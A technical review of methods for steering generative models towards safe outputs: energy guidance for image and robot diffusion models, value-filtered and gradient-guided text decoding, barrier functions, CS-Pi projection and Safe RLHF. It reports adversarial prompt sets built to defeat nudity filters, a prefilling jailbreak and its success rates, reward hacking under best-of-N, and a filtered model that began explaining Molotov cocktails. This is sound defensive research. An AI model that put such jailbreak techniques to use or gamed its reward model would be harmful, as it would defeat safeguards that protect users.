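1. The program runs the base model on x_t as usual.
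2. From the predicted noise or velocity, it computes the expected finished output. For a diffusion model this is (x_t − σ_t · predicted noise)/α_t, where α_t and σ_t are the known proportions of signal and noise.
3. It gives that estimate to the scorer, which can be an ordinary one that has never seen noisy data.
4. It traces the score back to x_t with the chain rule and adds the resulting gradient, times λ, to the denoising step.

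For a flow model, step 2 estimates the final output by assuming the current velocity stays constant until sampling ends. For example, if a robot joint is at position 2 a quarter of the way through sampling, with a predicted velocity of 4, its estimated final position is 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Early estimates are blurry averages of many possible outputs, so scoring them biases the result.

Advocates mainly argue that an operator can modify one rule without changing the model's weights or the other rules. Two penalties multiply the base distribution by exp(−λ₁E₁) and exp(−λ₂E₂), so each contributes a separate term to the gradient of the log density. The operator can add a rule by adding its term, remove it by deleting the term, or adjust its λ for one user. The plug-in estimate strengthens the argument because almost any already-trained differentiable model can serve as the scorer.

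### Steering image models away from nudity

*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) took this idea furthest for image safety. Its method involves no training and no image collection. The operator writes a short list of forbidden concepts, and a frozen general-purpose model acts as the scorer.

The experiments used two scorers. The first was CLIP, a network from OpenAI that converts images and phrases into vectors that lie close together when they match. The program measures how well the estimated image matches each of 17 words for sexual content and the names of 100 everyday categories. It exponentiates the matches, averages them within each group, and takes the log of each average. The score is the first group's result minus the second's. Exponentiating lets a single strong match dominate the average. The second scorer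 was InternVL2-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its score is the log of the odds that it answers "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the image contains revealing nudity or sexual content.

Either score converts into a probability p that the image is unsafe. If p is below 0.5, the program leaves the step unchanged. Otherwise it adds some fresh noise and moves the array against the score's gradient with a strength of 10p. Because p times the gradient of the log-odds equals the gradient of −log(1 − p), this rule amounts to classifier guidance towards "safe" with a scale of 10, applied only when the image looks unsafe. The program can intervene early because the estimate soon shows recognisable content. In a 50-step run, a celebrity's face was already recognisable at step 10.

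The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and four sets of prompts (147, 79, 1,000 and 142 prompts) that other researchers had built to produce nudity despite safety measures. A separate nudity detector, NudeNet, judged the results. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images and the FID, a statistical distance between real photographs and images generated from 30,000 harmless captions. Lower is better for both.

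| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 93.4 | 74.7 | 95.2 | 67.6 | 20.50 |
| SAFREE (steering) | 40.4 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 25.4 | 23.51 |
| SGF (steering with example images) | – | 5.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 23.73 |
| CURE (edits the weights) | 10.7 | 1.3 | 16.9 | 28.1 | – |
| Energy steering with CLIP | 10.5 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 21.8 | 20.73 |
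| Energy steering with InternVL2-8B | 11.2 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 21.11 |

The test compares steering with CURE, which changes the model's weights. Steering with InternVL2 came within about one image of CURE on two prompt sets and did better on the other two. This is encouraging for steering, but Tan and colleagues took CURE's figures from its paper because its full code was unavailable, so they did not run the two methods side by side. The prompts also predate energy steering, and nobody optimised them to fool its scorers. A strength of the test is its independent detector, whose results show that the gradients changed the pictures rather than only fooling the scorer.

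Image quality held up well on this old model, though Tan and colleagues noticed fine artificial texture in some steered pictures. Quality fell more on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering with CLIP cut the unsafe rates from between 57% and 70% to between 14% and 22%, but FID nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 56.3. Tan and colleagues call this slightly degraded, which seems to understate the loss. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did better, with unsafe rates between 4% and 13% and FID rising from 25.6 to 35.3. On both newer models, steered images matched their captions only slightly less well.

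A larger scorer didn't reliably help. The four-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 let through more unsafe images than the two-billion version on every prompt set. The one-billion version blocked nudity about as well as the two-billion version but almost doubled FID in a smaller quality test. It's hard to predict how useful a scorer's gradients will be from its size or general ability.

Tan and colleagues also tested how easily rules combine by adding celebrities' names to the forbidden list to stop the model depicting them. Steering suppressed up to 18 of 20 people at once while leaving the others recognisable. This is weaker evidence than the nudity tests because a smaller CLIP model judged the pictures, and it may make the same mistakes as the scorer used for steering. Generating an image took 6.7 seconds with CLIP, 10.3 with InternVL2 and 4.0 without steering.

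### Steering robot movements

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this way of guiding plans. Engineers had usually trained a network to predict how the world responds to actions, then searched for the plan with the highest predicted reward. The search often exploited the network's errors and returned plans that scored well but made no sense. The paper's system, Diffuser, generates the whole plan as one array, with a column of positions and actions for each moment. The base model is trained on recorded behaviour, which pulls the plan towards physically plausible movements. A second network, trained on noisy plans, predicts the total reward, and its gradient shifts each denoising step towards higher reward. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again.

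Diffuser learned block stacking from 10,000 demonstrations. Janner and colleagues then gave the frozen model new tasks by changing only the guide, which combined a term for the desired arrangement with a term for keeping the gripper in contact with the block. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Diffuser scored 45.6 at building towers in a specified order and 58.9 at rearranging blocks, while two reinforcement-learning methods scored zero on both. On standard locomotion tasks with a fixed goal, it averaged 77.5, close to the best rival's 78.9, so its advantage was mostly in adapting to new goals.

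Diffuser can also enforce some conditions exactly. To make a plan begin at the robot's current position, the program overwrites the plan's first position with the current one after every denoising step. This works for values known in advance, but a rule such as "never enter this region" doesn't specify a value to write in.

*OmniGuide* (Song, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies energy guidance to two large robot models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of arm movements. At each sampling step, the program estimates the finished movement, calculates where points on the arm would travel in three-dimensional space, evaluates the energies there and carries the gradient back to the joint values. Because the energies are defined in three-dimensional space, the same obstacle rule can work for different robots.

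The collision energy is −log(distance to the nearest obstacle), so it pushes a point away with strength 1/distance. A point 2 centimetres from a table gets five times the push of a point 10 centimetres away. An attractive energy, proportional to squared distance, pulls the gripper towards an object that a vision-language model has located. A third energy guides the gripper along a path from a human hand or a motion planner. Before full denoising begins, the program can sample several starting noises, roughly denoise each and keep the one with the lowest energy.

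Song and colleagues report that guidance raised the success rate from 28.7% to 82.4% and the safety rate, the share of runs without a collision, from 7.0% to 81.0%. In a separate analysis, choosing the starting noise reduced collisions by 18%, guiding the denoising by 34%, and doing both by 46%. Combining guidance for finding the right object with guidance for avoiding obstacles worked better than using either alone, which supports the advocates' claim that penalties combine. On a real robot arm, with ten trials per task, guidance also beat a method that corrected the base model's movement afterwards. But the simulations used perfect depth information, so they provide little evidence about the effect of errors in locating obstacles.

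Even at the 81% rate, about one run in five had a collision. An exact sampler would never produce a plan that touches an obstacle, because the energy becomes infinite at contact. The sampler used in practice caps the gradient to keep the arithmetic stable, scores an estimated plan and takes steps of finite size, so some plans still hit obstacles. Raising the guidance strength makes the arm safer up to a point, after which the guidance interferes with the task and success falls. Song and colleagues set the strengths by hand and acknowledge that soft guidance gives no strict guarantee. Computing the gradients halved the control rate from 30 to about 15 updates per second, still fast enough to react to a person blocking the way.

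### Gradients for text

Gradients are harder to use with language because a word can't be changed by a small amount. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, by Lin and Zhang of Purdue University, uses them to suggest whole tokens. The method represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the reward model's gradient gives a rough estimate of how the reward would change if another token replaced it. When the base model's next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, the method inserts the token with the highest estimated reward, then lets the model continue until the entropy exceeds the threshold again. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

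This addresses the coverage problem directly, because an inserted token can start a sentence that the base model would rarely have begun. Lin and Zhang tested it with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and the model continues from them. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned, the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time without steering, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with gradient guidance. When they removed the gradient and sampled segments from the base model instead, the attack's success rate rose from 26% to 38%, so the gradient accounts for much of the gain. The steered model refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.0% for the unsteered model and 0.4% for best-of-64.

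With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, the attack success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%. Lin and Zhang changed both models at once, so it's unclear which change was responsible. They also looked for reward hacking on a test of academic knowledge. As best-of-N considered more answers, its reward kept rising but its accuracy peaked and then fell, while gradient guidance kept getting more accurate up to eight refinements. They attribute this to gradient guidance using few candidates, which gives it fewer chances to find the reward model's errors. An earlier method, SEA, used gradients to alter all the token probabilities directly, and in their tests it often produced incoherent text.

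Language models can also use diffusion. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) steered PLAID toward text that matches a regular expression, a formal pattern that can describe, for example, a valid data file. PLAID denoises a continuous representation of a whole passage and turns it into words at the end. At each step, it can give a probability for every token at every position, treating the positions as independent. An algorithm uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the text will match the pattern.

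For example, a pattern might accept only "cat" and "cut". If the first letter is c with probability 0.7, the second is a with probability 0.3 or u with probability 0.5, and the third is t with probability 0.5, the probability of a match is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability replaces the classifier's gradient in the guidance formula. Kim and colleagues call the calculation exact, which is true when positions are independent, but the words in a real sentence depend on each other.

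With this guidance, 68% of the generated data files matched the required pattern, which left about a third invalid even though a computer can check the rule perfectly. In six groups of natural-language tests, between 86% and 97% of the passages in each group matched. The text was about as predictable to another language model as PLAID's unguided text, but a fluency rating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 46.0 to 35.8 out of 100. Generation took two to three times as long.

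### Accurate classifiers with misleading gradients

Kim and colleagues also trained three ordinary classifiers to recognise matching text. The classifiers were fairly good at this, ranking a matching example above a non-matching one between 74% and 81% of the time. When they were used to guide generation, however, none of the data files matched, and at most 2.3% of the natural-language outputs did. Guidance from the best of the three raised that classifier's own rating of the text from 0.4 to 0.6, but the text was no closer to following the rule.

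Ho and Salimans raised the concern in 2022 that classifier guidance can look like an adversarial attack, a search for small changes that fool a classifier. A classifier is trained to give the right probability at each point, but guidance uses the slope, which training never checks. The probabilities can be nearly right everywhere while the slopes are steep and point the wrong way, just as a corrugated roof can stay within a centimetre of a flat one and still have steep slopes.

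Sahu and colleagues prove that a classifier can become almost perfect without its gradients becoming more accurate. They multiply the true probability p(y | x) by 1 + δ · sin(n·x₁), where x₁ is one of the input's coordinates. This changes the probability by a fraction of at most δ, but changes the slope of its logarithm by about δ·n. If δ = 1/n, the classifier's error approaches zero as n grows, while its gradient error stays the same. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, the classification error, measured by KL divergence, fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the average squared gradient error stayed near 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the classifier still improved, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

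Sahu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a smooth classifier with small error also has accurate gradients. The data must lie within a bounded region, as pixel values do, and the property must have nonzero probability. At every noise level, the classifier's error must be small, and its slope and curvature must stay within limits that the true probability also satisfies. If the classification error is ε², the average squared gradient error is then at most about d·ε/σ_t², where d is the number of values in the array and σ_t² is the noise variance. This ignores logarithmic factors and the rarity of the property. Sahu and colleagues also show that the dependence on ε can't be improved. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in squared gradient error therefore requires a hundredfold reduction in classification error, and the guarantee is weakest near the end of sampling, when little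 noise remains.

Their bound on the finished samples also contains the factor 1/P(y)^γ, where P(y) is the share of the base model's outputs that have the property and γ is the guidance scale. With γ = 5, this factor is about 1.7 when 90% of outputs are safe and 100,000 when only 10% are. The true error may be far below the bound, but the guarantee is of little use where steering is most needed, on prompts that usually produce unsafe outputs.

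Developers can make a classifier smoother, which can improve its guidance. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in whether their internal functions had sharp corners. The two were almost equally accurate (86.7% and 86.1%), but the smooth one guided the diffusion model to produce more digits that an independent classifier recognised. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) trained a classifier to resist adversarial changes, which makes its gradients correspond better to visible features, and human raters preferred the resulting images. Sahu and colleagues concede that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions of their theorem. The theorem also assumes a classifier trained at each noise level, so it doesn't cover using CLIP or InternVL2 to score an estimate of the clean image.

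## The case for forbidding unsafe outputs outright

A soft penalty leaves some probability on every harmful output, and it leaves more when a clever prompt has made that output likely. Supporters of hard constraints want to multiply that probability by zero, which rules the output out however likely it was before. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) argue in *CS-Pi*, a paper on robot arms, that safety rules are usually binary anyway, since an arm either hits a wine glass or misses it.

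Excluding every harmful output moves a model's output distribution away from the base model's. If the base model's outputs are safe with probability s, removing the harmful ones and rescaling the rest gives a KL divergence of log(1/s) from the base model, the smallest that any method of excluding them can achieve. The divergence is about 0.11 when 90% of outputs are safe and 2.3 when only 10% are. Supporters of exclusion accept this, but exclusion is difficult in practice because a program has to recognise harmful outputs, preferably before it finishes generating them, and find safe ones to use instead.

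### Filtering tokens by their forecasts

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) turns the value function into a hard rule for text. The value V of an unfinished answer is the probability that it will end safely if the base model continues it. The program may choose only tokens that keep V at or above a threshold c, and those tokens keep their relative probabilities. In the earlier example, 90% of the endings after token *a* are safe, as are 50% of those after token *b*. A threshold of 0.6 removes *b*, while a threshold of 0.4 leaves both tokens' probabilities unchanged, whereas a tilt of any strength would change them.

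With exact forecasts, the filter would exclude harmful answers completely, even at a low threshold. The value of the text so far is the average of the values after each possible next token. If the text is at or above c, at least one next token must be too, so the program never runs out of choices once it has found an acceptable first token. When the answer is complete, its value is either 1 or 0, and 0 is below any positive threshold. (Einbinder and colleagues prove something more modest, that the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model and always has at least probability c of ending safely.)

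The threshold therefore mostly determines how early the program intervenes. With a low c, it waits until an answer has nearly gone wrong. With a high c, it acts at the first sign of trouble and disturbs many answers that would have turned out fine. Einbinder and colleagues call these "unnecessary interventions" and prove a limit on them. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Among base answers that end safely, the share that the filter disturbs is at most

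c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

where the average covers the prompts behind those safe answers.

The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, which start at (1 − p)/p and change as the answer grows. Among answers that end safely, the average change at each token is zero, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Because the odds can't be negative, Ville's inequality gives them at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times their starting value. The filter intervenes when the odds rise above (1 − c)/c, so the chance that it interrupts an answer that would have ended safely is at most the starting odds divided by (1 − c)/c.

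For prompts that the base model answers safely 99% of the time, the bound is about 1% at c = 0.5 and 9% at c = 0.9. For prompts it answers safely 90% of the time, the bound rises to 11% at c = 0.5 and 100% at c = 0.9, where it rules nothing out. A few risky prompts can also dominate the average. If nine tenths of the safe answers come from prompts with p = 0.99 and one tenth from prompts with p = 0.5, the bound at c = 0.5 is about 11%, nearly all of it due to the prompts with p = 0.5.

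### Calibrating an imperfect forecast

In practice, the program has only an estimate of V. Einbinder and colleagues get theirs from a small three-layer network that reads the language model's internal activations. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each. Its errors break the fair-game property, so the bound no longer applies, and they replace it with a calibration procedure:

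1. Draw new answers from the base model and keep the safe ones.
2. Record the lowest forecast that each of them reached at any token.
3. Set c as high as possible while letting no more than roughly a chosen share α of those lowest forecasts fall below it. With 860 safe answers and α at 5%, for example, the exact formula allows 42.

On average, the filter then disturbs a new safe answer with probability at most α. This is true however bad the network is, as long as new prompts come from the same mix as the calibration prompts. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many harmful answers reach the user. A network that couldn't tell safe text from harmful text would still pass calibration, and its filter would disturb harmful answers no more often than safe ones.

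Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with small open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, on three public prompt sets. The table compares the filter with Controlled Decoding, the tilting method from 2024; both use the same value network. The first three numeric columns give the share of answers that a judge model rated harmless, and the last gives α.

| Prompts | Base model | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Safe answers the filter may disturb |
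|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 65% |

The filter clearly improves on the base model, but its lead over Controlled Decoding is less certain. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails the lead is three or four percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of about two, so chance could explain it. The lead on PKU-SafeRLHF is too large to be explained by chance, but it comes from a setting that lets the filter disturb up to 85% of safe answers, and Einbinder and colleagues advise against going so high. They also ran Controlled Decoding at a low strength, chosen to match the filter's threshold, although they used strengths up to fifty times greater in other tests.

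Gentler settings achieved much less. On HH-RLHF with α at 5%, the filter left 83% of answers unchanged, but the harmless share was 0.83, no better than without the filter. Raising α to 65% brought the harmless share to 0.96 and left only 31% of answers unchanged. At the 5% setting, the filter changed about 17% of all answers, but its limit allows changes to safe answers amounting to only about 4% of the total. Most of the changed answers must therefore have been harmful to begin with, and most of them seem to have stayed harmful. This suggests that the network could detect when an answer was going wrong, but that removing a few tokens at a low threshold did little to make the answer harmless.

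Filtering made some responses worse. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filtered version began with the same disclaimer but then started describing the device "for educational purposes".

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the network's training data and judged the results. If it overlooks some kind of harm, the network never learns to avoid that harm and the scores don't show the failure. Einbinder and colleagues revised the judge's instructions until they agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples, or 91.4%. The remaining disagreement is larger than most of the differences in the table.

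The filter also lets a forbidden token through when no candidate passes. The program draws one token and, if that token fails, draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none pass, it uses the one with the highest forecast. This was uncommon at moderate settings (about 5% on HH-RLHF at α = 45%), but the rate rose to 68% at α = 85%.

Hard thresholds have an advantage when forecasts are slightly wrong. If each forecast can be off by up to η, the errors can change the probability that the tilt gives to a set of tokens by as much as tanh(λη/2), where λ is the steering strength. For λ = 10 and η = 0.1, this is 0.46. The filter doesn't change unless some token's true value lies within η of the threshold, though an error there can admit or remove a token entirely. Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter against Controlled Decoding with and without random noise added to the forecasts, and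 the filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. At the highest noise level, its share of harmless outputs on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.875, down from 0.935.

### A safety budget for each answer

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that their system, InferenceGuard, produces safe answers "almost surely", which in probability theory means with probability one. InferenceGuard gives each answer a safety budget, and a cost model subtracts from it as the text grows. While some budget remains, the system optimizes for helpfulness. Once the budget runs out, the answer receives an infinite penalty.

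In the central proof, a policy's expected cost is infinite if it gives even a one in a billion chance to an answer that exceeds the budget. So if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it must give all such answers probability zero.

The theorem assumes that costs are never negative, because otherwise later text could restore budget that earlier text had used. It also assumes that some policy can stay within the budget and that the program finds the best such policy. "Safe" means only that the cost model's total is within the budget, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the cost model assigns it a low enough cost.

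The working program only approximates this ideal. It uses a large finite penalty and searches up to 512 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, keeping the best quarter. A small trained network can forecast whether the budget will last. If every candidate fails, the program tries once more, excluding from each position the tokens that the failed candidates had there. If the new candidates also fail, it continues with them anyway.

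On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within the budget, as did 100% of answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which its developers had already fine-tuned for safety. Ji and colleagues measured both with the same cost model that guided the search, which favours their method. Even so, about 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget, which the ideal policy would never do. Beaver's perfect score reflects both steering and fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety measures, to future work.

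A budget for costs that add up over an answer also favours short answers. Ji and colleagues adapted ARGS, the token-by-token method described earlier, to account for safety costs. The adapted version often gave safe answers, but most were very short and got low scores from the reward model.

### Rejection and projection for robot plans

The case for hard constraints is stronger for robots, because a program can check a planned movement against a map. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which gives exactly the distribution the constraint defines but may need very many draws when safe plans are rare.

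Projection draws only one plan from the model and finds the safe plan closest to it. If a rule requires five centimetres of clearance and one point of the path passes at three, projection moves that point by two centimetres and leaves the others alone. The new plan meets the rule, but it may contain a jerk that appears in none of the demonstrations, or it may clear the glass but fail to reach the drawer handle. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore ask for plans that are "plausible" as well as safe, meaning that the base policy would be reasonably likely to produce them.

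They also explain why gradient guidance has trouble with hard rules. A yes-or-no test has no slope to follow, so guidance needs a smooth penalty, and it applies that penalty to a plug-in estimate that can be misleading. If the policy could still pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the estimate averages the two paths and may go straight through the obstacle. In one example, they found two arm positions that put the gripper at the same point to within 0.02 millimetres, but with the elbow in different places. Averaging the joint angles moved the gripper 31 centimetres away. A steeper penalty, which is closer to the true rule, makes this problem worse.

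### Barrier functions

Control engineers have another way to keep a machine inside a safe region. They describe the region with a function b(x) that is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. A control barrier function limits how fast b may fall. The condition is

rate of change of b ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 (unrelated to the α used in calibration). Suppose α(b) is half of b per step. A point with four centimetres to spare may lose two in the next step and one in the step after that, so it slows down as it approaches the edge and never crosses it. A point four centimetres inside the forbidden region has to recover at least two in the next step.

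Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this condition to denoising. Early on, many of the plan's points lie inside obstacles, and the condition forces them out as the noise disappears. At each step, the program takes the change v that the model proposes for the plan and finds the closest change u that satisfies the rule:

minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(x) · u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0 at every point x of the plan.

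This is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the condition holds throughout denoising, the finished plan is safe "with almost probability 1". In practice, the denoising steps must be small because the condition describes continuous change.

The strict version can trap a plan, because a point that lands on one side of an obstacle while the plan is still mostly noise can't cross to the other side later. Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies. One allows violations at first and phases them out, adding denoising steps at the end if necessary. The other starts with a looser boundary and tightens it until it matches the real one. All the versions need a safety function with a gradient.

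*CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) points out that SafeDiffuser's guarantee covers the denoising process, not the robot's movement through time, and applies its own barrier functions to that movement. A finished SafeDiffuser plan is a list of separate positions, and Xiao and colleagues leave safety between them to a lower-level controller. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) brings such a controller into the generation. Barrier functions guide the denoising, and at every step a controller refines the plan by optimising movements over a short horizon. The paper reports better safety and success rates than earlier methods in simulation and in an experiment with a physical Franka arm.

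### Projecting, adding noise and running the policy again

CS-Pi, which appeared in November 2026, tries to combine the efficiency of projection with the plausibility of rejection. It uses the projected plan as a starting point for another draw:

1. The program draws a plan from the unmodified policy. If the plan is safe, the robot carries it out.
2. If not, the program projects the plan onto the safe set and measures the distance δ that the projection moved it.
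3. It mixes the projected plan with fresh noise, n × plan + (1 − n) × noise, where n = k/(k + δ).
4. It runs the policy from that noise level to the end and checks the new plan.

The constant k sets the balance between rejection and projection. The method becomes rejection as k approaches zero and projection as k grows without limit. With k = 10, a plan that moved by 10 units gets 50% noise, and one that moved by 1 unit gets about 9%. A large correction therefore gives the policy room to choose a different route, while a small one keeps the next draw nearby. After a set number of rounds, the program can stop and use the projection of the last draw.

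Bhattacharya and colleagues compared four safety methods in a small test with two equally likely groups of outputs, one of which was entirely blocked by an obstacle. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked group. CS-Pi moved 85.9% of those to the open group, close to the 92.5% for exact rejection, while projection and SafeDiffuser moved none. All four methods made every output safe, but projection and SafeDiffuser left theirs at the edge of the obstacle, where the policy would almost never go.

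In the main simulated task, a seven-joint Franka arm had to move a four-centimetre cube from a shelf to a table. The researchers added obstacles that were not in the training data and ran 150 trials per method. A safe success means the arm finished the task without a collision.

| Method | Safe success | Reached the cube | Collided | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
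| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 240 |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 16.7% | 19.3% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% | 271 |

Gradient guidance had the fewest collisions, which counts against the claim that soft penalties are unsafe, but it avoided the obstacles mostly by keeping the arm away from the cube as well. Rejection failed on safety instead, because even a hundred draws often contained no safe plan. SafeDiffuser's poor result is not typical of it, since it had a perfect score on the simpler task of steering around obstacles on a flat surface, where CS-Pi scored 99.0%.

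CS-Pi's 81.3% is probably a little high by chance. Four more evaluations at the same setting gave between 70.7% and 78.7%, with an average of 75.8%, which is still well above projection's single result. Part of the gain comes from the final projection, since the rate was 74.0% without it. The method also behaved much like projection on this task. With k at 50, the average first correction was so small that the program added less than 1% noise, and larger amounts worked less well.

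Counting only model calls underestimates the running time because it leaves out the time spent projecting. A run took 76 seconds with CS-Pi, 49 with projection, 22 with gradient guidance and 4.6 without steering.

A hard rule can also give safety priority over preferences. In a version of the flat navigation task, the robot had to avoid obstacles and, if possible, stay near a certain height. CS-Pi first pulled each plan towards the preferred height, then projected it out of the obstacles, so the height preference could not override safety. With k at 30 or more, it met both goals on every run. Gradient guidance had to combine the two goals into one penalty, and it never met both at any of the five strengths tested.

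### A trial on a real arm

Bhattacharya and colleagues then used CS-Pi on a physical Franka arm with the π0.5 model, without training the model further for the task. The arm had to pick up an apple and place it on a blue plate without touching the obstacles. They ran each method ten times in each of two layouts.

| Method | Safe successes | Rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0.069 |
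| Gradient guidance | 5 of 20 | 25% | 0.139 |
| Projection | 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.099 |
| CS-Pi | 11 of 20 | 55% | 0.143 |

CS-Pi did best in both layouts, but its lead over projection is three runs out of twenty, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the unsteered policy is much less likely to be chance. CS-Pi usually had nothing to correct, because the policy's first plan was already safe 73.9% of the time. Further rounds found a safe plan in another 21.2% of cases, and the remaining 4.8% ended with the final projection.

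Only that final projection has a formal guarantee, which is that every plan it produces is safe if a safe plan exists and the solver finds the nearest one exactly. The solver did not achieve this on the real arm, where the typical plan still cut 9.7 millimetres into a forbidden region after the final projection. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the projection does not certify safety on the real arm. The arm also stopped about 50 millimetres short of each commanded position, so even a collision-free plan could end in contact.

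The map is another weak point. The program built it from a single depth camera at the start of each run, filled in the hidden half of each object by mirroring the visible half, and assumed that nothing would move. If the camera misses a glass, every method in the table will treat its space as free. A cost model that misses a kind of harm has the same problem, though a person can check a map of boxes against a real tabletop more easily than they can check a network's score for a paragraph.

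Finally, each plan covers only a short stretch of movement, so a plan can be safe throughout and still leave the arm where every plausible next movement hits something. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that CS-Pi can't recover from this, because it checks only the current plan. They also have no proof that its rounds converge on a safe and plausible plan, even when one exists.

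## The case for putting safety into the weights

Steering and hard limits need a scorer or a map every time the model generates an output. If that check fails or an operator switches it off, the base model is as dangerous as before. Supporters of fine-tuning would rather use the scorer during training and release a model whose ordinary samples are safe, so nothing extra has to run when it generates.

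They also expect better answers. A large fine-tuned model can use its full ability to interpret a conversation when it chooses its first word, whereas a small scorer may misinterpret a request until the answer has started to go wrong. Training can also teach answers that the base model would hardly ever give. Steering by sampling has to choose from what the base model offers, which probably held back the steered Llama models described earlier. Supervised examples avoid this limit by supplying the missing answers.

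Leading laboratories have relied on this approach. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report and Anthropic's published work both describe supplementing RLHF with safety prompts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) says that safety training typically mixes the supervised and preference-based methods described earlier. Laboratories don't always publish the details; Meta, for example, kept the full safety pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat private. These accounts are two or three years old, so current methods may differ considerably.

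### Safe RLHF

Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two answers they prefer overall. That is an awkward question when a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues separate the two judgements:

1. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
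2. A reward model R learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, so that harmful answers get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise R − λC, where the multiplier λ sets the price of harm.
4. Between updates, the program raises λ if the average cost is above its limit and lowers λ if it is below.
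5. The researchers look for prompts that still produce harm, add them to the data and repeat the process.

In symbols, the training solves

min over the weights, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ · (E[C] + d),

where d is a constant that makes the limit stricter as it grows. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the first answer wins by 4 to 3.5. With λ at 1, the second wins by 4 to 3. If training produces too many answers like the first, λ rises until the second kind becomes more attractive.

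Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of safety fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B, which had no prior safety training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers harmful before the fine-tuning and 2.45% after. Human judges also found the final model, Beaver-v3, more helpful than Alpaca. The improvement is large, although some of the test prompts came from the same red-teaming effort as the training prompts.

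The adjustable multiplier seems to improve the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also trained models with λ fixed at seven values between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate values still gave a worse balance than the adjustable version. Crowdworkers also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

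### Safety labels without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs two scoring networks and a reinforcement-learning loop. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, get rid of both by changing the data that DPO learns from. Each training pair has a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a safety label for each. The method applies a simple rule:

- If the preferred answer is safe, it keeps the pair.
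- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

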